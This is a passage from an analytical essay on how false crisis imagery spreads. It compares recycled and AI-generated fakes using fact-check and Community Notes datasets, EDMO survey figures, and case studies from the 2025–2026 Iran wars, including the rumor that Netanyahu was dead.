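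In her slides, Starbird applies the checklist to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, when a well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for months. She rated uncertainty and significance "extremely high", and rated the evidence "high" because residents had posted photos of oil on beaches and wildlife. But she gave these ratings years later, knowing that the spill had produced many rumors, and she rated seven of the ten factors "high" or above. A fair test would have people rate new rumors before anyone knows how far they will spread, and would include some that don't spread.

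## How much false crisis media is recycled and how much is synthetic

Nobody knows how many false pictures and videos people post during a war or a flood, because nobody can check a random sample of everything on social media. Researchers instead count the fakes that somebody has already caught, mainly using articles by professional fact-checkers and Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X. In both sources, authentic pictures with false captions far outnumber AI-generated ones, but AI's share has grown quickly since 2023. Most of these counts cover elections, celebrities and health as well as crises.

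### Fact-checks up to November 2023

*AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) provides the best historical baseline. Over two years, 83 trained raters read English-language fact-checks from 166 websites and recorded what kind of media, if any, each false claim depended on. They covered 135,838 claims, a few from the 1990s but most from after 2016. About 80 percent of the recent claims depended on an image, video or audio recording. Images were the most common type until 2022, when video overtook them.

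The raters also recorded how each image misled people. In a context manipulation, the picture may be untouched but the claim about it is false. In a content manipulation, somebody has altered the picture or generated it with AI. In a text-based image, the false claim is written on the picture itself. Context manipulations were the most common throughout, and content manipulations the least. AI images made up a tiny share even of content manipulations until spring 2023. They then multiplied, and by November they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits.

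Context manipulation includes more than recycled media. One picture in the collection showed startling prices on a real gas station sign that was in testing mode. The picture was authentic and did not come from another event. In about 40 percent of context manipulations, the raters could record no false date, place, identity or circumstances, so the total for context manipulation is best read as an upper limit on recycled pictures.

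Part of the rise in AI images may reflect fact-checkers becoming more inclined to choose them. Dufour and colleagues calculated the average number of fact-checks per image, which they called the Hype Index. For AI images, it rose sharply in early 2023, when many organizations separately debunked a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, but it soon fell back to about the level for other altered images. Duplicate articles can't explain the rise in AI's share, because the researchers counted each image only once.

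During 2023, fact-checkers also became less able to show readers the original version of an altered picture, as one would expect if more of the pictures had no original. Even so, Dufour and colleagues had not yet seen a major event in which AI-generated media dominated.

### Notes on X up to January 2026

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) provide a more recent count in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. They took 1.8 million notes that X users had written since January 2021 about posts they considered misleading. They searched the notes for words such as "photo" and "footage" and downloaded the posts those notes were about, if they were still online. The resulting dataset, CONVEX, contains 152,266 note-post pairs.

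The researchers classified each pair in two ways. They searched the note for phrases such as "reused photo" or "AI-generated", and they had Google's Gemma 3 model classify the pair using the post, its picture or video, and the note. If the two methods disagreed, the model classified the pair again with the phrase-based label as a hint, and the researchers used the majority label. Of the images, 60.2 percent were miscaptioned, 23.3 percent edited and 16.3 percent AI-generated. Of the videos, 75.6 percent were miscaptioned, 9.3 percent edited and 12.8 percent AI-generated. There were nearly four miscaptioned images for every AI-generated image, and nearly six miscaptioned videos for every AI-generated video.

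The researchers checked 600 pairs by hand and agreed with between 87 and 95 percent of the labels, depending on the category. Mistakes matter most in the largest category, "miscaptioned," where they disagreed with 9 percent of the labels on videos, which would be nearly 7 percent of all videos. AI's share of videos would be about 11 percent if none of those mislabeled videos were AI-generated and about 19 percent if all of them were. The same calculation for images gives a range of 15 to 21 percent. Miscaptioned media therefore remain the majority even after allowing for labeling errors.

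Averages over several years hide the rapid growth in AI images. The dataset has 1,524 from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. The number of notes about AI content often jumped around the time a company released a new tool, such as OpenAI's Sora 2 for video, or made one free. This fits the idea that people make more fakes when they become easier or cheaper to make, but a much-discussed new tool could also make note-writers quicker to suspect AI.

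The monthly number of Community Notes about edited media stayed fairly stable while the number about AI content rose. If people had mainly switched from photo editors to AI, as Simon and Altay thought some propagandists would, notes about edited media should have declined. However, Community Notes was expanding, so edited pictures could have declined even while the number of notes about them stayed stable.

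AI's share is smaller in a second count of notes on X. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, all with notes that raters had found helpful. They used Gemma 3 to classify a post as AI-generated if a note indicated that it was, and found 6,024 such posts, or 7.33 percent.

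Part of the difference comes from the denominators. Thirty percent of the other misleading posts had no picture or video. Among posts with one, AI's share works out to about 9 percent. The rest of the difference probably comes from timing, since Drolsbach and colleagues' data end before most of the growth in 2025, and from CONVEX including notes that raters never approved.

### Which posts spread further

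To measure virality, Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1 percent for that month among posts of the same type, image or video. For each category they then calculated

V = (category's share of viral posts) / (category's share of all posts)

A V of 1 means that a category is as common among viral posts as among all posts. V is also the category's chance of going viral divided by the average chance, which is 1 percent by definition. AI images had an average V of 1.56, so about 16 in every 1,000 went viral, compared with about 9 in every 1,000 miscaptioned images.

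| Category | Share of all posts | V | Approximate share of viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned images | 60.2% | 0.91 | 55% |
| Edited images | 23.3% | 1.02 | 24% |
| AI images | 16.3% | 1.56 | 25% |
| Miscaptioned videos | 75.6% | 0.97 | 73% |
| Edited videos | 9.3% | 1.13 | 11% |
| AI videos | 12.8% | 1.25 | 16% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and is approximate because V is an average of monthly values. Still, miscaptioned images outnumber AI images by about two to one even among viral posts, and for videos the ratio is more than four to one.

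This measure of virality depends mostly on likes. The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had 823 million likes and 115 million reposts. A like may lead the platform to show a post to more people, but liking a post isn't the same as passing on a rumor.

The data could also exaggerate AI's advantage because they include only posts that somebody wrote a note about. If note-writers mostly ignore AI pictures until they become popular, the unpopular ones will be missing and AI posts will look more viral than they are. AI posts did take longer to get their first note, which fits this explanation.

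Chrysidis and colleagues also compared likes with more active responses. They took the logarithm of each count and converted it to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that month's average. Their engagement index is

E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

Miscaptioned posts consistently scored higher than AI posts. The researchers concluded that people mostly respond to AI content by liking it, while miscaptioned content starts more discussion.

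The index measures reposts and replies relative to likes, though, so AI posts can score low and still get more reposts. For example, a post that is one standard deviation above average in both reposts and replies and 1.5 above average in likes scores −1. A post with average reposts and replies that is half a standard deviation below average in likes scores +1, even though fewer people reposted it.

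Drolsbach and colleagues found that misleading AI posts received, on average, 17 percent more reposts, 48 percent more likes and 40 percent more views than other misleading posts. After they adjusted for topic, tone, believability, type of media, number of followers and several other factors, the differences were 16 percent for reposts, 19 percent for likes and 12 percent for views.

AI posts got about 17 percent fewer reposts per view than other posts before the adjustment, and about 3 percent more after it. These figures are rough because they are ratios of averages, but they suggest that the low repost rate has more to do with what AI posts are about and who posts them than with AI itself. People may repost an AI-generated video of an air raid as readily as a recycled one.

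### Rumor or entertainment

Gemma 3 classified 19 percent of AI posts as entertainment, compared with 10 percent of other misleading posts. A smaller share of AI posts were about politics (39 against 47 percent) or health (4 against 11 percent), and a smaller share had a negative tone (61 against 72 percent). The model rated 77 percent of AI posts as having low believability, compared with 62 percent of the others.

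The AI posts were less gloomy and less believable, yet they spread further. This doesn't necessarily contradict the predictions that anxiety and belief make people pass on rumors, because rumor theory isn't meant to explain everything people share. Somebody who reposts a generated video of a dog rescuing a baby isn't trying to find out what is going on, and neither were Shibutani's bored storytellers. If many AI posts are like this, we can't use the average AI post to test whether frightened people share what they believe.

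But entertainment can't account for all AI posts. Politics was still their most common topic, with twice the share of entertainment, although some of the political posts were no doubt jokes.

The evidence on belief is also indirect. Drolsbach and colleagues' prompt stated that users had flagged every post as misleading, and asked for a rating of how plausible a general audience would find it. Human coders compared pairs of posts, and their judgments of which was more believable largely matched the model's ratings. But prediction 3 is about whether the people who shared a post believed it, which neither the ratings nor the comparisons measure. Posts of medium believability got fewer reposts than posts of low believability, the opposite of what the prediction would suggest. One possible reason is that the data leave out convincing fakes that nobody noticed.

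The detailed results on anxiety support the theory more than the averages do. Posts with a negative tone received 26.5 percent more reposts than neral ones, despite getting about 10 percent fewer views. Posts that the model classified as potentially harmful got fewer likes and views than harmless posts but more reposts. Political posts showed the same pattern compared with the reference group of miscellaneous topics. People seem to like harmless posts and repost alarming ones, as the theory would predict, since a repost, unlike a like, passes a warning on. But a negative tone can express anger or grief as well as fear, so this is weak evidence for prediction 2.

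The topic list had no category for wars or disasters, so these results can't show whether AI content spreads as rumor in a crisis.

### AI's share of European fact-checks

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded organization, surveys its network of fact-checkers every month and publishes how many of their articles dealt with content created or manipulated with AI.

In October 2025, such articles made up 12 percent of the total, a record at the time, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025). They included fake footage of Hurricane Melissa and the theft at the Louvre, as well as sentimental "AI slop" that people post to make money. The share reached 14 percent in November, when AI videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering were among the most widespread false stories, according to EDMO's *Pro-Russian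 and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025).

The AI-generated share was 16 percent in December. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) attributes the growth to the money engagement brings in, the usefulness of emotional content for polarizing people, and how quickly and cheaply organized campaigns can now produce convincing fakes. The share rose to 20 percent in January (EDMO, *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe*, 2026), fell to 17 percent in February (EDMO, *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news*, 2026), and returned to 20 percent in March (EDMO, *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran*, 2026). It was down to 11 percent in May and rose to 15 percent in June.

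| Month | All articles | Articles about AI content | AI share | Other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | 1,512 |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% | 1,281 |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | 1,353 |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% | 1,308 |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% | 1,042 |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% | 1,352 |

A higher share doesn't necessarily mean more AI fakes. In November the share set a record even though the number of articles about AI content fell by five, because the total number of articles fell faster.

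Between October and March, the number of articles about AI content rose by 128 and the number of other articles fell by 160. These figures don't show whether people were making AI fakes instead of recycling old footage or fact-checkers were spending more of their time on AI. If AI fakes doubled and everything else stayed the same, the same number of fact-checkers would still publish fewer articles about recycled footage.

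EDMO also counts articles rather than individual fakes, and several organizations may write about the same false story. In October, for example, fact-checkers in eight countries covered a claim that Hamburg had banned music lessons in its schools. One AI picture that spreads widely could therefore add as much to the monthly figure as eight that are each covered once. The remaining 80 to 90 percent of articles are not all about recycled media, because many false claims have no picture or video.

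### Why the share fell while the tools improved

In its October brief, EDMO expected AI's share to keep growing. The share grew until January but had fallen below its October level by May, although image and video generators had not become worse or more expensive.

The most plausible explanation is the news. In January, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, mass protests took place in Iran, and federal immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis. People posted AI-generated scenes of all these events. EDMO also cites an investigation by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita into a network of TikTok accounts that made money from AI videos of protests. In February, the main subjects of AI fakes were the Winter Olympics and newly released documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

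The war on Iran accounted for 39 percent of all fact-checks in March. If AI content featured in 11 percent of the other fact-checks that month, the same as its overall share in May, it must have featured in about 34 percent of those about the war. Its overall share could then have fallen to 11 percent by May simply because fact-checkers were no longer writing much about the war.

Rumor theory predicts more rumors in a crisis, but it doesn't directly predict that AI fakes will make up a larger share of them. That share would grow only if a crisis increased AI fakes more than recycled ones. This could happen if people want pictures of something so specific that no old footage fits, such as Maduro in American custody. Separate figures for AI's share of articles about each topic would show whether this is right.

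Another possibility is that fact-checkers missed more of the AI fakes. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six automated systems on AI images and miscaptioned authentic ones. RINE, a specialized detector, caught 75 percent of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39 percent of those from late 2025. Gemma 3's detection rate fell from 82 to 62 percent. The real rates are probably lower, because the test included only AI images that somebody had already recognized as AI-generated.

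If fact-checkers miss a growing share of AI-generated fakes, AI's measured share of all fakes can fall while its true share rises. Suppose that 20 out of 100 fakes are AI-generated and the rest are recycled. If fact-checkers catch all the recycled fakes but only 80 percent of the AI ones, they find 16 AI fakes out of 96, or 17 percent. If AI fakes later rise to 25 out of 100 but fact-checkers catch only half of them, they find 12.5 out of 87.5, or 14 percent.

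This is a good reason to be cautious about long-term trends, but it probably doesn't explain the drop in spring 2026. Even RINE's detection rate fell by only about one percentage point a month, while AI's share of fact-checks nearly halved in two months. Fact-checkers also don't rely on automated detectors alone.

Fact-checkers may have become less interested in AI fakes, as they did after the excitement over the Pope's jacket in 2023. The panel also changes, with between 32 and 38 organizations answering EDMO's questionnaire each month from October to March. Either could shift the share by a few points even if what people posted stayed the same.

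### How many AI fakes people believed

The most detailed information about individual AI fakes comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examines 112 Full Fact articles from January 2025 to March 2026. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24 percent of Full Fact's fact-checks in that period, compared with 8 percent a year earlier.

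In most of the 112 cases, Full Fact only suspected that AI had played a part. It was certain in 33 and almost certain in another 13. If the 112 cases make up the 24 percent, the certain ones are about 7 percent of all its fact-checks, and the two groups together are about 10 percent. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), a short article by one of the researchers, omits this uncertainty, saying that AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks.

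Full Fact looks for claims that are spreading widely, could affect people's lives or would teach readers about a common trick, so its cases aren't a random sample. It also often drops investigations that prove inconclusive. In 68 of the 112 cases, the evidence included a glitch, such as a soldier with three hands. Such mistakes are becoming rarer. In 13 cases, the evidence included an invisible Google watermark that only special software could detect. Fakes with no watermark and no obvious glitch are therefore more likely to be missing from the count.

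Crises were also a minority of the cases. Twenty concerned war or violent unrest and 15 accidents or disasters, possibly with some overlap, while 71 involved politics. Many of the political fakes imitated Prime Minister Keir Starmer's voice to announce invented fines and restrictions.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues then asked which fakes could have done specific harm, such as causing violence or losing people money. They asked four questions in order and set a case aside as soon as it failed one:

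| Reason for setting the case aside | Cases | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The false detail made little difference to what people understood | 17 | 95 |
| Acting on the claim would have had no serious consequences | 19 | 76 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | 52 |
| Believers lacked the means or motive to cause harm | 6 | 46 |

Of the 112 cases, 66 had little or no potential for harm. Because of the order of the questions, the researchers considered belief in only 76 cases, and nearly a third of those failed because too few people believed them. The number of believers needed depended on the kind of harm, since hurting a large company's sales takes thousands while a violent attack may take only one.

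View counts were a poor measure of how many people believed a fake. A fake video of a cruise ship dumping human waste into the sea had more than 1.8 million views, but most commenters recognized it as AI-generated. Commenters aren't typical of viewers, though, and some people who believed the video may not have commented. More than half of the fakes with at least a million views had little or no potential for harm.

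The 17 cases that made little difference include AI pictures of real events. One showed Maduro in American custody, and US forces had in fact captured him. Counts of AI fakes include pictures like this, which support true rumors, so they don't measure how many rumors are false.

The basic law of rumor helps explain why some of the crisis fakes had little effect. An AI image appeared to show the Burj Khalifa, Dubai's tallest tower, on fire after an Iranian attack. People living in Dubai had the most reason to care, but they knew the tower wasn't burning. People abroad were easier to fool, but most of them had much less at stake.

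## The Iran wars of 2025 and 2026 and recent disasters

The picture of the Burj Khalifa on fire came from the second of two recent wars with Iran. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites a few days later. The fighting lasted 12 days. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the US attacked together and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. A ceasefire began on April 8, but both sides broke it repeatedly, and the US struck Iran again on May 7. On June 17 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on ending the war, but fighting resumed on July 8.

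The wars are a good place to see how rumor theory copes when fakes are nearly free, although nobody could hold anything else constant.

### Old footage, video games and AI

When Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel began bombing Gaza, old footage from Syria circulated with new captions, as did clips from the military video game Arma 3. Image generators already existed, but Dufour and colleagues found that real pictures with false captions were still the norm.

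In June 2025, AI-generated videos of the war were the most widely circulated false content in the EU, according to EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025). Some showed Ben Gurion airport in Tel Aviv in ruins. People also presented an old video as an Iranian attack on the headquarters of Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and video game footage as the downing of an Israeli F-35. EDMO wasn't sure why AI videos had spread most widely, but suggested that realistic ones had become easy and cheap to make, and that real pictures were scarce, partly because Israel had asked people not to share images of the places Iran had hit. Fakes had become cheaper to make just when there was little genuine evidence to compare them with, so we can't tell from this war which mattered more.

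The New York Times found more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks of the 2026 war, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*. That figure counts only AI fakes, so it doesn't show what share of all false images and videos were AI-generated. Recycled footage was still common. Tuquero's *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* found footage of the 2015 Tianjin explosions circulating again, after people had passed it off as a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2022. Full Fact (2026) lists a video of a Russian attack on Kyiv that users presented as an Iranian drone strike on Bahrain. *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims about the war, saw a shift over time from misused photos and videos to AI-generated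 ones.

People sometimes used both recycled and AI-generated media to support the same claim. After Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, users shared a video from June 2025 and a photo from 2013 as proof that missiles had struck it, and AI-generated images of a burning ship flooded social media. The US said the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged. Comparing the recycled and AI-generated posts could show whether synthetic media has an advantage, but researchers would need view and repost counts for each post, along with the follower counts of the accounts that shared them.

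The AI fakes also looked different from real combat footage, which is usually shot from a distance and at night. Many of them showed mushroom clouds and glowing hypersonic missiles, like a Hollywood film. In Allport and Postman's experiments, a story drifted toward what people expected as it passed through several people, but someone writing a prompt can start with what people expect.

Cheaper tools don't seem to have greatly increased the number of different claims. *Iranian State-Affiliated False Claims Tracker* (Sadeghi, Howard and Lin, 2025) listed 26 false claims in the two weeks from June 13, 2025, or about 13 a week. Lahiri (2026) reports that NewsGuard counted 18 false claims by Iran in the first week of the 2026 war, compared with five in the two weeks before it. The rise from 13 to 18 is modest for a much larger war, and the opening week of a war is probably the busiest. NewsGuard's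 analysts can check only so many claims a week, which may have kept both numbers down. Still, the carrier story suggests that AI may increase the number of pictures attached to a claim more than the number of claims.

### The war's share of fact-checks

EDMO's monthly survey of European fact-checkers is the best available time series for testing whether false claims rise and fall with an event's importance.

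| Month | Articles about the war | All articles | Share | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 212 | 1,502 | 14% | Twelve days of war |
| March 2026 | 665 | 1,690 | 39% | Fighting all month |
| April 2026 | 174 | 1,644 | 11% | Ceasefire from April 8 |
| May 2026 | 44 | 1,558 | 3% | Ceasefire, with US strikes on May 7 |
| June 2026 | 18 | 1,361 | 1% | Memorandum signed on June 17 |

EDMO published the April figures in *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026), the May figures in *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026) and the June figures in *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026).

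The pattern seems to fit the basic law and the prediction about decay. The war's share was highest during the bombing, and the number of articles fell by about three quarters in April and again in May.

The percentages overstate the difference between the two wars because the 2025 war began on June 13, which left fact-checkers 18 days of that month to write about it. They published about 12 articles a day in that period, compared with about 21 a day in March 2026. The later war also involved more countries and threatened Europe's oil supply, which could explain the higher rate even if better video generators had no effect.

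Monthly totals can also hide how quickly interest fell, which daily counts would show. If fact-checkers kept up March's pace during the seven days of fighting in April, they wrote about 150 articles that week. That leaves 24 for the rest of the month, or about one a day, close to the rate in May. In that case, false claims about the war almost stopped when the bombing did. But the totals would look much the same if interest had peaked in early March and then declined gradually, as it does in the mathematical models when spreaders keep meeting people who have already heard the rumor.

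The theory predicts that rumors fade when a matter is settled or loses importance. The ceasefire settled very little, since the two governments still disagreed about Iran's uranium and about who could use the Strait of Hormuz. The matter had become less important in one sense, because fewer people were in immediate danger. EDMO gives a simpler explanation, that disinformation follows the news and the media had partly turned to other subjects. But attention isn't the same as importance in the basic law. A blocked oil route can matter a great deal to a family with a heating bill even if it is no longer on the front page.

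Fact-checkers also follow the news. Between March and April, the number of articles they published about the Iran war fell by 491, while the number about everything else rose by 445. Articles about the war in Ukraine rose from 81 to 156. Elections in Hungary and Bulgaria account for some of that increase, but the number of false claims about Ukraine is unlikely to have nearly doubled just as fact-checkers had more time. In March, they probably left some similar claims unchecked.

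The renewed fighting in July offers a rough test of whether false claims return with new attacks. According to Perspectify's *Old UAE fire clip falsely linked to Mideast war* (2026), the fighting set off a large wave of falsely shared pictures, including old footage of a burning building in the United Arab Emirates that posts described as American missiles hitting an Iranian target. For July 18 alone, Lead Stories' *War in July 2026* (2026) lists two fact-checks of computer-made videos, one showing a B-52 bomber being shot down and the other an Iranian attack on a base in Jordan. The theory predicts this return because new attacks raised new questions. A similar wave in May, when little was happening, would have been harder for the theory to explain.

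NewsGuard's list is consistent with a longer-term decline in new claims. It had 151 claims on August 28, according to Marchl and colleagues, an average of about six a week since the war began. By November 13 it had 169, an average of fewer than two new ones a week since August 28.

### When the satellite images disappeared

Commercial satellite images had become one of the main ways for outsiders to check claims about a war. On March 2, for example, CNN published images of a smoking operations center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack (Columbia Journalism Review, *Blind Spots*, 2026).

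Planet, the California company that supplied many of these images, normally releases them within a few hours. That month it introduced a 96-hour delay, and a week later it extended it to 14 days for all of Iran, nearby allied bases, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones. The company wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied troops and civilians, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). Its competitor Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. On April 4, Planet announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so (Shakil, 2026).

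Ordinary rumor-spreaders had no part in this change in the evidence, so it can be used to test the role of ambiguity. Some of what followed fits the theory well, because people faked the kind of evidence that had become hard to get. The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian government, published a supposed satellite image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar that was actually a Google Earth picture altered with AI. Accounts posing as independent investigators posted other AI-generated satellite images.

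The timing fits less well. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC journalist who verifies footage, said on March 4 that the war might already have broken the record for viral AI fakes, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. The New York Times published its count on March 13, only days after the delay had grown from four days to two weeks. Many of the fakes had therefore spread before images became really scarce. After Planet began withholding images altogether in April, the number of fact-checks about the war fell sharply.

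The basic law, R = i × a, multiplies importance by ambiguity, so it can explain a fall in rumor even during a blackout. Articles about the war fell by a factor of 15 between March and May. If rumor fell by the same factor while the blackout doubled ambiguity, importance must have fallen by a factor of 30. Nobody measured importance or ambiguity, so there is no evidence for or against this explanation. It may be more useful to consider the number of open questions. A missing image matters when there is a new strike to check, and there were far fewer strikes during the ceasefire. Total uncertainty could have fallen even if each remaining claim became harder to settle.

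Satellite images were also only one source of information. *Blind Spots* describes investigators who found other ways to challenge official accounts during the blackout. EDMO's *AI and more shaping Gulf war perceptions in Europe* (2026) points out that both sides issued contradictory statements about matters such as the war's effect on oil prices. Allport and Postman had listed conflicting reports as a separate cause of ambiguity, and satellite images cannot resolve a dispute about who asked whom for a ceasefire.

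Importance, ambiguity and editors' choices all changed together in these months, so we can't tell from the war's share of fact-checks how much each contributed. Comparing different claims from the same weeks would be more informative. Residents of Tel Aviv could see whether their skyline was on fire, but hardly anyone outside the military could look inside an American base in Qatar. If ambiguity matters, claims about bases should have lasted longer after the images disappeared, while claims about Tel Aviv should have lasted about as long as before. EDMO's *Weekly Pulse* (2026) provides a hint of this, since in late July it was still addressing claims that Iran had completely destroyed American bases it had damaged. This is weak evidence, because it is only one example and fighting had just resumed.

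### Propaganda and payment

The anxious employee in Rosnow's work and the public that lacks news in Shibutani's both want to know what is going on, but some of the people behind the false pictures of the war already knew or didn't care.

Iran's state media had an obvious interest in claiming victories, and two of their false claims did not require AI. They announced that Iranian forces had shot down an advanced American drone called LUCAS, but the wreckage they showed was a Russian-made drone painted black, according to ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026). Another official broadcast claimed to show some of more than 40 foreign tankers waiting for permission to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The ship in the video was an empty Iranian tanker at anchor.

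Boasts like these seem to have been typical of both wars. *Ballistic Fakes*, a study of the 2025 war by the Israel Internet Association, analyzed 592 fact-checks by 50 organizations in 15 languages. The Jerusalem Post reports that most of the false content exaggerated military power, whereas propaganda in the war between Israel and Hamas had often portrayed the other side as immoral. In Knapp's American collection of 1942, only 2 percent of rumors expressed wishes. The difference is partly because Knapp collected what ordinary people told one another, while fact-checkers collect public posts, including those of governments. It is also because only two groups in Israel did much fact-checking during the 2025 war. They published 58 checks, so many rumors that Israelis told each other in Hebrew must have gone unrecorded.

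How much of the false material governments produced is less clear. NewsGuard found that its 169 claims overwhelmingly favored Iran, but only a handful had started with Iranian state media. Marchl and colleagues suggest that bombing had damaged the state broadcaster's ability to produce them. Sympathizers abroad could have produced the rest, as could people who had noticed that posts showing American ships burning got a lot of views.

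State material could also reach people through sources they trusted. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying a photo agency with images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without disclosing their source. The agency's pictures, some of them very likely AI-generated, reached *Der Spiegel* and other German outlets through a French distributor. In the Netherlands, the news agency ANP removed about 1,000 photos related to Iran from its database, according to DW. Simon and Altay had argued that people can rely on reputable publishers to check pictures. That is still sensible advice, but it works only if the publishers' own suppliers are reliable.

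Money is the other motive the theory leaves out. X shares revenue with some users according to how many people see their posts, which, as Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* explains, rewards sensational content whether or not it is true. For such a user, the expected profit on a clip is

p × v − c

where p is the chance that the clip takes off, v is the payment if it does and c is the cost of making it. Suppose that one clip in 100 takes off and earns $200. The average clip then earns $2. Someone who pays an editor $50 a clip loses $48 each time, but someone who generates a clip for 10 cents makes $1.90 and has every reason to make another thousand. The numbers are invented, but they show why free fabrication should matter more to people paid by the view than to a government, which would gladly pay $50 for a good fake. Recycled footage was always just as cheap, though there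 is only so much of it.

In the first week of the war, X announced that it would suspend users from revenue sharing for 90 days, or permanently, if they posted AI-generated war footage without disclosing it, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). The policy lowers v for people who are caught. It doesn't affect propagandists who never wanted the money, or people who repost an old explosion with a false caption, because they aren't using AI. If payment was an important cause of the flood, undisclosed AI videos should have declined more after the announcement among accounts that earn money from X than among accounts that don't. Some of the accounts that earn money might also have switched to recycled footage, and X has the data to check both.

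These motives weaken rumor theory less than they might seem to, because the theory is mainly about why people pass a claim on. A frightened woman in Bahrain may repost a video for Rosnow's reasons even if its maker made it for the money. But makers who are paid for views will produce fakes about whatever people are already watching. The number of fakes will then rise and fall with attention, and importance will seem to be driving it even if most of the people who share the fakes are neither anxious nor uncertain.

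### The rumor that Netanyahu was dead

One of the most widespread false stories in Europe in March 2026 was that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that the videos Israel released of him were AI-generated, a story that did not depend on a fake video.

The conditions favored rumors. The war had begun with the killing of one country's leader, so the death of another was easy to imagine, and leaders in wartime don't disclose where they are. During the 2025 war, people had claimed that Netanyahu had fled to Greece. In 2026, a misleading video appeared to show a strike hitting his house, and people shared AI-generated pictures as proof that he or Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was dead or badly hurt.

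Netanyahu then appeared on camera, but this did not end the rumors. Social media accounts called a genuine press conference a deepfake, and some viewers thought they saw six fingers on his hand. On March 15 he released a video joking about the reports of his death, and people said that it was AI-generated too. GetReal Security, a company that detects AI-generated media, found no sign that AI had generated the video, and other pictures of the same occasion confirmed that it was real.

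EDMO calls this "reverse disinformation". Bayes' rule, used earlier for a picture of a refinery fire, shows what cheap fakes can and can't explain about it. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Netanyahu is dead. If he is alive, he will certainly appear in a video. If he is dead, there is a chance, f, that the government will release a fake one. After seeing a video, the viewer should believe that he is dead with probability

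(0.1 × f) / (0.1 × f + 0.9)

If fakes are hard to make and f is 0.02, the viewer's probability that Netanyahu is dead falls from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent, and the denial works. If the viewer is sure that a government would fake a video, f is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent. So distrust of video can stop a denial from working, but on its own it can't make anyone more convinced that he is dead.

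The supposed sixth finger can change a viewer's estimate. Suppose that half of all fake videos show something wrong with a hand, compared with one real video in 20, because of blur or an awkward angle. For the viewer with an f of 1, noticing such a hand raises the probability that the video is fake from 10 to 53 percent. For the viewer with an f of 0.02, the probability is still only about 2 percent. These figures assume that people notice the hand in passing. If thousands of people search the video frame by frame, somebody will find an odd-looking hand in almost any recording, real or fake. The discovery is then not evidence that the video is fake, and the viewer with an f of 1 should go back to 10 percent.

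People who looked for extra fingers were following what had been good advice for spotting AI images. Like the people Suczek observed who believed that Paul McCartney was dead, they also treated denials as part of the cover-up. Their theory required less imagination, because by 2026 it was widely known that software could make a convincing fake of a prime minister, whereas McCartney's doubters had to imagine a lookalike who could sing.

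People also misidentified or dismissed evidence of real events. During the 2025 war, people said that a photo of a body in the rubble came from Syria, but EDMO's *The First AI War* reports that it was authentic and from Tehran. In 2026, users and X's chatbot, Grok, wrongly said that footage of a devastated school in the Iranian city of Minab came from another country. NewsGuard found that claims that real media was AI-generated became more common as the war went on. Much of the ambiguity came from people knowing that AI tools could make such media.

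American officials also found the existence of fakes convenient. President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, both correctly said the footage of the burning carrier was false, PolitiFact reports. But Trump also accused Western media, without evidence, of coordinating closely with Tehran, and the head of the US broadcasting regulator threatened stations' licenses over their war coverage.

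### Fires, earthquakes and an outbreak

Disasters are a useful comparison because they have no warring governments producing propaganda. If most false war pictures came from governments and their supporters, disasters should produce far fewer false pictures.

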